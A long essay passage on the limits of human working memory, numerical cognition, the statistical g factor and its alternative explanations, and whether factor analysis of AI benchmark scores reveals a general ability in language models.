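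Later researchers found that seven was too high. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Cowan put the limit at three to five chunks. In an ordinary span test, people can silently repeat the start of the list and group the items as they arrive. When a long list stops without warning, they can't do this, and they recall only about the last four items. In 2000, Miller told Cowan that he remembered the economist Herbert Simon saying "George had the right idea, but the wrong number." Miller also said he had known of the lower figure when he wrote his article.

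Researchers still disagree about what limits working memory. In one theory, it has about four slots, and anything that doesn't get a slot is lost. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes the other theory, in which there is no maximum number of items, but they all share one resource, so each extra item makes the memory of the others less precise. The standard test, digit span, may not quite measure how many items a person can remember. *Memory span as a measure of individual differences in memory capacity* found that people's digit spans were related to how well they remembered the order of events, but not to how many items they remembered.

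Limits of about four appear with very different material, which suggests a single general mechanism. People can remember three or four objects from a picture, and newer studies find that they can also judge the number of objects at a glance only up to three or four. People who do well on one of these visual tasks tend to do well on the other. Cowan thinks the limit is on how many things a person can attend to at once. But *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* notes that the psychologist Alan Baddeley attributes capacity limits to several separate, specialised stores and gives attention a different role. Either explanation could account for limits of around four.

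### The student who remembered eighty digits

In *Skilled Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1980) tested how far practice could raise memory span. Their volunteer, S.F., was an undergraduate with an average memory. A researcher read him random digits, one per second, and he repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong. Over 25 months and more than 250 hours of testing, his span rose from 7 digits to about 80. No previously recorded span was more than a quarter as long.

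On the fourth day S.F. said he had reached his limit, but on the fifth his score jumped. He was a good long-distance runner, and he had started to treat groups of digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some groups, such as 896, could not be times, so he later turned these into ages, remembering 896 as a very old man of 89.6. Another volunteer, who never found a method of this kind, hardly improved and left after a couple of weeks.

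Chase and Ericsson tested whether S.F. relied on running times to remember digits. When they gave him lists that he could not divide into running times, his score on the first lists fell almost to where he had begun. He recovered partly by converting other numbers into times, for example by treating 564 as 5 minutes 64 seconds and remembering it as 6:04. When every group was a possible running time, his span rose from about 15 digits to 19.5.

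They also had him recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before he answered. This should have emptied his short-term memory, but he lost little except the last group of digits. By the end of the two years he could recall more than 90% of the digits he had heard in an hour's session. He was evidently storing the digits in long-term memory and using what he knew about running to retrieve them.

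S.F.'s short-term capacity does not seem to have grown. He still grouped digits in threes and fours, and when he had more than four groups, he had to combine them into larger ones to keep their order. After three months of practice with digits, his span for consonants was about six. As far as anyone could tell, he had no rare gift. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes a programme that taught a similar skill to two people with average spans. They turned digits into dates or objects and used the method of loci, imagining things at places along a familiar route.

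S.F.'s skill was therefore extremely narrow, although none of it was innate. He acquired it in a less narrow way, by applying his knowledge of athletics to an unrelated laboratory task, which is hard to explain if each subject area has its own isolated memory.

### Whether training memory improves reasoning

People with larger working memories tend to do better on tests of reasoning, so many researchers hoped that training working memory would improve reasoning. This would be transfer, in which training on one task improves performance on another. Psychologists call it near transfer when the tasks are similar, such as two memory games, and far transfer when they are not, such as a memory game and an intelligence test.

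*Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) summarises an analysis that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, with nearly 22,000 participants. The training included memory exercises, video games, music and chess. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about two points on an IQ scale. But many of the studies compared trained people with people who had done nothing, and the trained people may expect to do better and try harder. Gobet and Sala therefore looked only at studies whose control group had done some other activity, and corrected for negative results that might have gone unpublished, which reduced the average effect to 0.00. There was still evidence of near transfer after the same kind of check.

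The type of exercise may matter. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared span training, in which people hold a list and repeat it, with updating training, in which they keep replacing old items with new ones. Updating training improved abilities other than memory by 0.12 standard deviations, while span training had almost no effect on them (0.008). The difference was not quite statistically significant. The analysis accepted studies with any control group, active or not, so the 0.12 is open to the same doubt as the identical figure in Gobet and Sala's uncorrected analysis.

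The best evidence on the other side comes from a randomised trial in schools, reported in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2025). Children aged six and seven did memory training as part of their ordinary lessons. Their working memory improved substantially, and so did their geometry, their ability to resist distraction and their scores on a test of fluid IQ, which measures reasoning about unfamiliar problems. One good trial cannot outweigh the hundreds of samples that Gobet and Sala counted, but young children in a classroom may respond differently from adults at a computer.

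Ordinary schooling has a much clearer effect on test scores. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ scores by one to five points. Clever children tend to stay at school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would be misleading. Some of the studies therefore used changes in the law that made whole age groups stay on. Others compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but have had different amounts of schooling.

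A year of school lasts much longer than a course of memory training, and it also teaches vocabulary, arithmetic and ways of tackling unfamiliar questions. The gain in IQ could come from many such skills without any increase in a shared general ability. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary found support for this in a 2015 study of about 1,000 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took others at about 70. After the researchers adjusted for the scores at 11, extra education was associated with better results on particular tests rather than with a general improvement across all of them.

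The failure of far transfer counts against the popular idea that the mind is like a muscle, which any exercise will strengthen. It does not rule out a general mechanism. A general system could have a fixed capacity that does not grow with use, just as running a program does not add to a computer's memory. S.F.'s results are what we would expect from such a system.

### Mental abacuses and expert calculators

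Children in parts of India, China and Japan learn to calculate by imagining an abacus. On the Japanese type, each column stands for one digit and has a bead worth five and four beads worth one. Students practise on a real abacus, then picture it and move imaginary beads, often twitching their fingers. Some can add long columns of numbers faster than most people can enter them into a calculator.

Michael Frank and David Barner reported in 2012 that children in India who calculated by picturing an abacus stored the image column by column, as a few units that each had a detailed structure. The usual working-memory limit of three or four units still applied, but each unit could be any digit from 0 to 9, so the 20 beads of a four-digit number made up only four units. Frank and Barner also had people calculate while speaking. This disrupted ordinary adults' arithmetic much more than the trained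 users', so the trained users were apparently doing exact arithmetic largely without words. Baddeley's separate stores for speech and images would explain this well.

Barner and colleagues later ran a three-year trial with 204 Indian schoolchildren, aged five to seven at the start. They randomly assigned the children to abacus lessons or extra ordinary mathematics. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but their working memory and other basic abilities did not change. Children who began with better spatial memory benefited more, so the training made better use of this capacity without enlarging it.

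Expert calculators do something similar with their knowledge of numbers. Chase and Ericsson note that their skill usually gives them, as a by-product, digit spans two or three times the normal length, but that they organise numbers in groups of no more than about six digits. Practice also changes how they calculate. Delaney, Reder and Staszewski write in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement* that new strategies often speed up arithmetic by replacing several steps with a single fact recalled from memory.

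To multiply 86 by 47, the example from the start of this section, an expert might notice that 86 is twice 43, and that 43 and 47 are each two away from 45. The product of 43 and 47 is therefore 45² − 2². If the expert knows that 45² is 2,025, the answer is 2,021, and doubling it gives 4,042. The expert's working memory is no larger than anyone else's, but this method requires holding only one number at each stage.

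### Number without number words

Some understanding of number comes before any schooling. In 2000 Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke showed six-month-olds pictures of dots until they lost interest, then changed the number of dots. The babies looked longer when it changed between 8 and 16, but not when it changed between 8 and 12. Older children and adults can tell apart numbers that are closer together, but their accuracy also depends on the ratio. Without counting, they can tell 80 dots from 160 as easily as 8 from 16. Psychologists call this ability the approximate number system, and Spelke counts it among the systems of core knowledge.

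Véronique Izard and colleagues found signs of a sense of number in newborns, who looked longer at a picture when the number of objects in it matched the number of sounds they were hearing. Because the babies were matching sounds to pictures, they can't simply have been comparing two images. Tali Leibovich and other critics reply that a larger set also tends to be longer, denser or bigger in area, and that researchers cannot remove all these differences at once. Newborns might have a general sense of "more" rather than a sense of number. Either sense would be too imprecise to establish that 47 × 86 is 4,042 and not 4,043.

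Studies of two peoples of the Brazilian Amazon provide evidence about where exact numbers come from. The Mundurukú have words for numbers up to about five, and use even some of these loosely. Pierre Pica, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues reported in 2004 that Mundurukú speakers could compare large sets of dots, and judge whether two sets together outnumbered a third, about as well as French adults. They did worse at exact subtraction. The researchers showed them some dots going into a can and some coming out, then asked how many were left. The answer was never more than two, so the Mundurukú had a word for it, but they made more mistakes as the starting number grew, while French adults made hardly any.

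The Pirahã appear to have no exact number words. When Frank and colleagues laid out objects one at a time, Pirahã speakers used the word *hói* for a single object. When the researchers started with ten objects and took them away, some speakers began using *hói* when there were still six, so it probably means something like "few". The Pirahã did well when asked to lay out as many balloons as there were spools of thread in front of them. They made mistakes when the researchers hid the spools first or dropped them one by one into a can. This suggests that they understood that two sets can match exactly, but had no way to remember an exact number.

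The matching result is less secure than the memory result. Peter Gordon had earlier found that Pirahã adults made mistakes even with the objects in view. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora found the same in 2012 in a village where nobody had taught number words. Everett and Madora suggested that the people Frank's team tested had benefited from earlier lessons with invented Pirahã number words.

The Pirahã also have little use for exact numbers, so their way of life might explain the results just as well as their language does. Evidence from deaf homesigners in Nicaragua helps separate these explanations. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied four who had jobs, used money and lived among people who count, but had never learned a language with number words. The homesigners held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, and for sets larger than three the number of fingers was often close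 but wrong. Living in a society that uses numbers is apparently not enough to learn exact numbers.

These findings make it very unlikely that people are born with exact arithmetic. Counting words seem to be an invention, like paper or the abacus, that helps people remember exact quantities they would otherwise remember only roughly. The mental abacus shows that such an invention need not consist of words. Children also take time to master counting. Many three-year-olds can recite the numbers to ten but hand over a random handful when asked for four.

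Nativists and empiricists can both accept this. Spelke thinks children arrive at exact numbers by using language to combine the approximate system with another innate system, which tracks up to three or four individual objects. An empiricist can say that children learn the counting routine as they learn any other routine, and later work out what it is for. In *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children*, six sessions of memory practice seemed to improve exact but not approximate calculation, as we would expect if only exact calculation relies heavily on working memory. But each group had only about 30 children.

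### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured a different limit, on speed. They estimated that people's behaviour carries about ten bits of information a second while they are doing a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this counts only differences that affect the outcome, such as which key a person presses, but not how hard they press it.

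| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing 120 words a minute | 10 characters a second × about 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising a string of 0s and 1s | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |

A character of English carries only about one bit because the surrounding letters make it easy to predict. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Slow fingers cannot explain the low rates in the table, since the last three rows are record performances and the cube inspection hardly involves the hands.

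Zheng and Meister calculate that the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, at least 100 million times what a person uses to guide a task. They also calculate that someone who absorbed ten bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. If that is right, Jacob Cannell's claim that 99.999% of the information in an adult mind comes from culture would require genes to contribute less than about 40 kilobytes.

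The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski developed this objection in a published comment, arguing that controlling movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. For conscious tasks, however, Sauerbrei called the argument for the estimate "pretty airtight".

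Zheng and Meister had considered unconscious learning, though not this kind of control. Their example is kittens whose visual cortex changed because they grew up seeing only vertical stripes. Learning that lines fall within a range of 40 degrees rather than 180 amounts to log₂(180/40), or about two bits. But this counts only the simplest fact about what the kittens saw, so it does not show that the brain learns so little from everything else.

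The figure also measures the information in a person's output rather than the amount of thinking behind it. Someone who considers a legal case for an hour and then answers "guilty" has produced one bit, however much reasoning went into it. "About ten" also covers a wide range, since the estimates for reading and for recognising objects run from 28 to 50. The table still shows that skilled people doing very different things work at rates within a factor of four of one another, while their senses work many millions of times faster.

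### Three readings of a limit

One reading of all these limits is that people have a general system with too little capacity. The best evidence is that being able to write on paper removes nearly all the difficulty of multiplication. Paper would not help much if the mind were unsuited to multiplication. The similar limits for words, digits and objects also support this reading, as does the narrow range of speeds.

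The difficulty with this reading is that the brain seems to have plenty of neurons. Zheng and Meister point out that a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can make simple decisions much as monkeys do, and that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies. Yet people can follow only one conversation at a party, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, so something other than the number of neurons must be limiting them.

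Another reading is that the system is specialised for other work. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains first evolved to steer animals towards food and away from danger. An animal can only be in one place and move in one direction at a time, so it never needed to pursue several paths at once. If human thought reuses this machinery to move among ideas, it would have inherited the same restriction. Memory champions who store digits along an imaginary walk may be turning an unnatural task into a natural one. Sauerbrei's point about movement also fits this reading, because it implies that much of the brain's capacity is used for something else.

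Better performance with certain material is weak evidence of evolved specialisation, though, because practice also improves performance. Running times helped S.F. because he ran, and everybody has spent years finding their way along streets. The approximate number system is stronger evidence, since newborns have had no practice. People estimate quantities quickly and without effort but struggle to keep 3,760 in mind, as we would expect if they had evolved to estimate but not to calculate exactly.

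The remaining possibility is that the limit results from generality. A system that can think about anything must be able to connect any item with any role, for instance 3,760 with "total so far" and 6 with "still to multiply", and then drop the connection a moment later. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that working memory is limited in its ability to maintain these temporary connections. In two experiments, people studied lists of words and then had to recall a particular one. The longer the list, the more often they gave another word from the same list, but they very rarely gave a word that had not been on it. They still remembered the words but had lost track of where each one belonged.

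A specialised system can avoid this problem. Each cell in the retina always responds to the same patch of the scene, so a million signals can travel to the brain together without confusion about which patch each one represents. Zheng and Meister also speculate that the brain needs its billions of neurons to switch between thousands of small tasks (making tea involves about 45) and to send the right information to each.

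Of the three readings, the idea that generality limits capacity best explains why a brain with so many neurons can hold so few things at once. But generality does not have to limit a system in this way. An ordinary computer keeps millions of arbitrary connections without mixing them up, because each item has its own address. Oberauer's result is therefore about how brains achieve flexibility. The three readings are compatible, since a brain limited in this way might also have a small store or an ancestry in navigation.

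A limit on capacity cannot by itself show that a system is specialised, because whether a mechanism is domain-general does not depend on how much it can handle. A computer with little memory runs the same kinds of program as one with a lot, but fails on large files. High capacity does not show that a system is general either, since the optic nerve carries up to 100 million bits a second and serves only vision.

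The AI researcher Julian Togelius argues that human intelligence is not general because there are tasks people cannot do. In *Copernican revolutions of the mind* (2021), he points out that people are hopeless at searching databases or factoring large numbers, and that no amount of training would let them compete with a computer from the 1980s. He does not think using paper would change this, because the calculation would then be the work of a "human-plus-filing-cabinets system". *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on AI safety, takes the opposite view. People can chunk complicated things into simpler ones, as when they think of a mass of traders as a market, and can write down what they can't hold in mind, so the essay treats any remaining limit as one of quantity.

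Togelius is right about what an unaided person can achieve, and this matters if "general" means performing well at everything. But the examples are poor evidence of a specialised mechanism. Most people who can find the factors of 91 could use the same method on a 50-digit number, given enough paper and a few billion billion years. The essay goes too far in the other direction, because paper may not overcome people's limits in every subject as it does in arithmetic. To show that the mind is specialised, researchers need tasks that people can do in one subject but not in another, even when the memory demands, time and practice are equal. Cosmides came close with her puzzles about cassava and tattoos, but she could not equalise practice.

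## Why scores on different mental tests rise together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for instance, is more likely than average to be good at continuing a pattern of shapes. The term "general intelligence" in psychology comes from this correlation, which Egeland counted among the evidence that the mind contains general mechanisms. But a mind made entirely of specialised systems could produce the same correlation, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

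### Extracting a factor from school marks

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman compared boys at a preparatory school on their class rank in four subjects, their musical ability and the smallest difference in pitch they could hear. He adjusted the class ranks for age because older boys tended to rank higher. The correlations with pitch perception come from only 22 boys.

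A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps predict the other. All of Spearman's correlations were positive. Four of the six measures show the pattern.

| | Classics | English | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| English | 0.78 | – | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.54 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

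Oddly, musical ability went more closely with classics than with an ear for pitch.

Spearman thought each score combined a general ability with something specific to the subject. A score's loading measures how closely it follows the general ability. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two scores is the product of their loadings, so the correlations among three scores are enough to work out all three loadings. Classics correlated 0.78 with English and 0.66 with pitch, and English correlated 0.54 with pitch. The loading for classics is therefore √(0.78 × 0.66 ÷ 0.54), or 0.98. The same method gives 0.80 for English and 0.68 for pitch.

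These loadings fit the three correlations exactly only because we calculated them from those correlations. Music provides a real test. Its correlation of 0.63 with classics implies a loading of about 0.65, which predicts correlations of 0.52 with English and 0.44 with pitch. The actual correlations were 0.51 and 0.40.

Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in a score that is associated with the general factor. This share averages about 62% across the four measures.

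Psychologists now use computers to extract the g factor from large sets of tests. David Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, writes that g typically explains 40–60% of the variation in scores. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), puts the usual figure at around a third. The share depends partly on which tests people take, since g explains more of the variation when the tests are similar.

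Larger studies disproved Spearman's simplest theory, because some tests correlate more closely than their loadings on a single factor predict. Spearman had already noticed that two Latin exercises had something in common that two French exercises lacked. Psychologists therefore put g at the top of a hierarchy, above broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge. One proposed test for AGI uses the same hierarchy. g is a dependable summary. According to David Krakauer, the g factors from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and g predicts how well people do in education and at work.

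### Correlations without a general ability

Spearman left open whether the cause was a single function or several, calling it a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) explains that Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the scores could arise without a general ability.

Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small elements, all independent, so that being strong in one says nothing about the others. Each test draws on a random selection, and a person's score is the total strength of the elements it uses. If one test uses 25% of them and another uses 36%, they use 250 and 360 elements, and we should expect them to share 90. When all the elements vary equally, the correlation is the number shared divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

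90 ÷ √(250 × 360) = 90 ÷ 300 = 0.3

The total number of elements cancels out, so the expected correlation is √(0.25 × 0.36). This equals 0.5 × 0.6, a product of two loadings, just as in Spearman's theory. A third test that used 49% of the elements would correlate at 0.35 with the first test and 0.42 with the second. If we put these three correlations into the calculation that gave 0.98 for classics, the first test gets a loading of 0.5 on a general ability, even though this example contains no such ability.

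Shalizi simulated 1,000 people taking 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities. Only three of the abilities contributed to every test. A single factor nevertheless explained 48% of the variation, and the scores passed a standard check for whether one factor was enough. Over 1,000 repetitions with new selections of abilities, a single factor explained an average of 29% of the variation.

When all the tests in a set correlate positively with each other, factor analysis always produces a leading factor that correlates positively with every test. Shalizi found a similar factor in cars, because price, weight, length and horsepower tend to rise together. That factor amounts to the size of the car, which is a useful summary of these features but not a hidden cause of them. Designers of intelligence tests also favour new tests that correlate with existing ones, which makes a large general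 factor more likely.

Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson's model only restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and that Thomson never meant it as an accurate picture of the mind. *Measuring mental capacity* agrees that statistics cannot tell the two models apart, but says they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. This difference matters to the blank-slate dispute because Thomson's elements could be parts of specialised modules, with each test using several modules at once. Shalizi thinks something like this fits the evidence best. A page of Shalizi's notes, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), points to a similar model by Cristina Rabaglia, Gary Marcus and Sean Lane that takes more account of brain anatomy.

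Thomson's model proves that positive correlations are not enough to establish a general ability, but it does not prove that people lack one. The model also fits real scores imperfectly, since Shalizi's simulated scores passed the single-factor check that real intelligence tests usually fail.

### Mutualism and process overlap

In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the theory that abilities help each other grow, whereas Thomson's elements do not affect one another. For example, a larger vocabulary makes written problems easier to follow, and better reasoning helps a reader work out what new words mean.

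A simplified version shows how this produces correlations. Let *v* and *r* be the levels that a child's vocabulary and reasoning would reach alone, and suppose each ability also gains a fifth of the final level of the other:

- final vocabulary: *V* = *v* + 0.2*R*
- final reasoning: *R* = *r* + 0.2*V*

If two children would each reach a vocabulary of 10 without help, but one has an *r* of 5 and the other an *r* of 15, their vocabularies end up at about 11.5 and 13.5. If *v* and *r* vary equally across many children, *V* and *R* will correlate at 0.38 even when *v* and *r* are unrelated.

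If mutualism is right, a person's vocabulary today should help to predict how much their reasoning will improve. Vocabulary would add nothing to that prediction if a single fixed general ability lay behind both scores and we already knew the person's general ability. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Abilities Seem to Reinforce Each Other in Adolescence* describes a study in which Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary.

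This favours mutualism over the simplest single-cause theory, but the researchers observed people's abilities rather than changing them, so good teaching might have caused both kinds of gain. Mutualism also doesn't easily explain why memory training fails to improve other abilities, unless the benefits take years to spread.

Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model. They think each test requires some processes specific to its subject and general ones for directing attention and keeping track of information. The general processes contribute to many more tests, so scores on different tests correlate. Unlike in Thomson's model, strength in one process cannot make up for weakness in another. Someone who keeps losing track of the steps will fail a number puzzle despite being good at arithmetic, and will fail a word puzzle for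 the same reason.

Process overlap theory therefore predicts that scores on different tests will correlate more strongly among people with low scores, because the same weakness limits them on all the tests. Psychologists have often found this pattern since Spearman described it in the 1920s. The pattern is not decisive evidence for the theory, because tests that are too easy can also reduce the correlations among high scorers. Unlike Thomson's model, the theory requires some domain-general mechanisms, but it treats g as a summary of several of them rather than as a single ability.

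### Evidence from brains and genes

Brain scans provide independent evidence of domain-general mechanisms. Certain frontal and parietal regions, which the neuroscientist John Duncan and colleagues call the multiple-demand network, become more active as a task gets harder, whether it involves words, numbers or the positions of objects. This is better evidence of such a mechanism than g is, because it comes from activity within each person's brain rather than from differences between people.

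Studies of brain damage connect the network to test scores. In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues reported on 80 patients with damage to limited areas of the cortex. The more of the network a patient had lost, the further their reasoning had fallen below its estimated level before the damage. The amount of damage outside the network did not predict this loss. But damage elsewhere can take away a single ability, such as reading or recognising faces, and Shalizi notes that factor analysis had predicted none of these specific losses. It is also uncertain whether the network explains much of the difference in test scores between healthy people.

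Genes also affect many abilities at once. Robert Plomin and Yulia Kovas called such genes "generalist genes" in 2005. Some of the evidence comes from comparing one twin's reading score with the other's mathematics score. If the two scores match more closely in identical twins than in fraternal twins, some of the same genetic differences probably affect both subjects. Researchers express the overlap as a genetic correlation, which is 1 if exactly the same genetic influences affect both abilities and 0 if the influences are unrelated.

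Javier de la Fuente and colleagues (2021) looked for this overlap directly in DNA, using seven tests, each taken by between about 11,000 and 330,000 people. On average, a shared genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variation in a test's scores, with a range from 9% for one test to 95% for another.

Genes can affect many mental abilities at once even if there is no general learning ability. A gene that made every nerve fibre carry signals faster could improve face recognition, grammar and navigation together, even if a separate system handled each. *A Modular Mind* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) makes this point about signal speed and the amount of grey matter. Thomson's model would also produce genetic correlations, because tests that share elements also share the genes that affect those elements.

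The heritability of g does not prove that it is a single thing. Height and blood fat levels are both heritable, so a score that added them together would be heritable too, but as Shalizi points out, this would not make the score meaningful.

### General factors in other primates

If general intelligence evolved, other primates might have it to different degrees. Robert Deaner and colleagues compared published results for 24 groups of closely related species, on tasks ranging from tool use to memory. A single factor explained about 85% of the variation. Simon Reader and colleagues compared 62 species using records of innovation, tool use, learning from others, deception and getting at hidden food. One factor explained over 65% of the variation.

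Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, argues that such results favour general intelligence, because a module can evolve only for a recurring problem and an animal that innovates is solving a new one. But Lefebvre also reports that chimpanzees account for 60% of recorded primate innovations, and that chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchins together account for 96% of recorded tool use. A few species may therefore strongly influence these correlations.

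Amici and colleagues object that species averages hide differences between individuals, and that combining studies with different methods can create misleading patterns. They analysed how 99 animals from seven species performed on 17 tasks, which tested self-control, memory, tracking hidden food as cups moved, and choosing the cloth or string that would bring food closer. Overall differences between species explained 17% of the variation, and a factor specific to each kind of task explained another 17%. Differences between individuals explained little. They conclude that primate minds are at least partly modular.

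Results within species are mixed. Esther Herrmann and colleagues found that no single factor could account for chimpanzees' scores, while another team found a general factor in 22 cotton-top tamarins. A general factor explains 23–44% of the variation in mice, but Amici and colleagues point out that nearly all the tasks involved spatial navigation.

Even if a single factor explained much of the difference in test scores across species, that would not prove that they have a general mechanism. Separate abilities could have evolved together because they were all useful for the same way of life. Animals that live in groups, for example, might benefit from both coordinating with others and remembering who did what.

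### How people differ and how minds work

The g factor describes differences between people, so it cannot show by itself what any one person's mind is like. A species whose minds consist entirely of separate modules, with no general learning mechanism, could still have a large g factor. If some members ate better than others as children, and better nutrition improved every module, the well-fed members would score higher on every test.

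If students with identical general learning mechanisms each had 1,000 hours to divide between Latin and mathematics, those who spent more time on Latin would have less for mathematics. Their marks in the two subjects would correlate negatively, even though each student used the same mechanism to learn both. If they all divided their time in the same way and had the same lessons, they would all get the same marks, and there would be no differences for a factor to summarise.

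The existence of g is therefore not evidence for or against massive modularity, though Egeland took it as evidence against. A general mechanism that varied from person to person would also produce g. To decide between the modular and general explanations, researchers have to find out whether the same process within one person does different kinds of work, as they try to do in studies of the multiple-demand network.

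### AI models as test-takers

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks (standard sets of questions) as the tests. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that a general factor explained about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

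Newer studies have found a large factor too. One factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 81.5% among 83 models on six kinds of creative task in *AGC-Bench* (2026). *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, but also finds that two smaller factors mattered. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that one factor fitted well, except that scores on benchmarks with similar content, such as two that include mathematics, were more closely related than that factor explained, much like Spearman's Latin exercises. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) also applies factor analysis to benchmark scores, but cautions that the analogy with human test-takers is mathematical rather than cognitive.

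David Krakauer found the largest factor, which explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. But the models came out over more than two years, during which scores on everything improved. Testing toddlers alongside teenagers would similarly make human abilities seem closely linked, which is why Spearman adjusted for age. When Krakauer adjusted for release date, the factor still explained 77%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also warns that release dates and computing power inflate the correlations between benchmarks. It reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks on the same subject and still 0.68 between benchmarks on different subjects.

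Krakauer also argues that general ability in AI is breaking up into specialities. Among models released after September 2024, the leading factor explained only 64% of the variation on four benchmarks, down from 92% in an earlier period. This is weak evidence, because the later figure comes from four models. Krakauer also found that most correlations turned negative after he removed the general factor, with an average of −0.24. But when five tests have nearly equal loadings, as these did, removing their factor makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25, whatever the models are like.

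Model size is another possible explanation for the factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined scores on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after adjusting for size. The leading factor also tracked size, so Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and two factors of similar importance replaced the dominant one. However, nearly the same two factors appeared in a version that ignored size and only allowed for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of the scale, so the correction for size does not explain why the dominant factor disappeared. A factor that tracks size could still be an ability, since larger networks may do better on many tasks because they are better general learners.

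Language models' scores on different tests may also rise together because of their training data. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Differences in the amount and quality of that text can explain why some models score higher than others, though the text they all share cannot. A model trained on more of the internet is trained on more mathematics, law and computer code, so its scores in all three may rise even if it learns each separately. To distinguish this from a shared ability, researchers would need to vary the subjects in the training text independently while keeping the model's design and size the same.

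Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes two possible explanations for why AI models' scores on different tests rise together. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because AI companies work on all of them. The first component in Epoch AI's data explained about half the variation in scores. A second component, which was only borderline significant, distinguished models that were good at using computers to carry out tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, and this pattern of strengths and weaknesses seemed to match the company's priorities at the time. Epoch AI takes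 this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

A better test would use an unusual benchmark that no company had prepared for. If the general factor still predicted the scores, the deep explanation would become more likely. But outsiders rarely know what data a model was trained on, so they have trouble telling which tasks are unusual for it.

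## LeCun and Hassabis on whether general intelligence is a coherent idea

Asking whether AI models share a general ability makes sense only if the idea of a general ability is coherent. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

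LeCun argued that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." For example, he said, computers easily beat people at chess because playing well means exploring a huge tree of moves and replies, and people have neither the speed nor the memory for it. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes an earlier talk in Paris in which he made the same case and called "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer.

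Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problems it learns from, but said an architecture like the brain's could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

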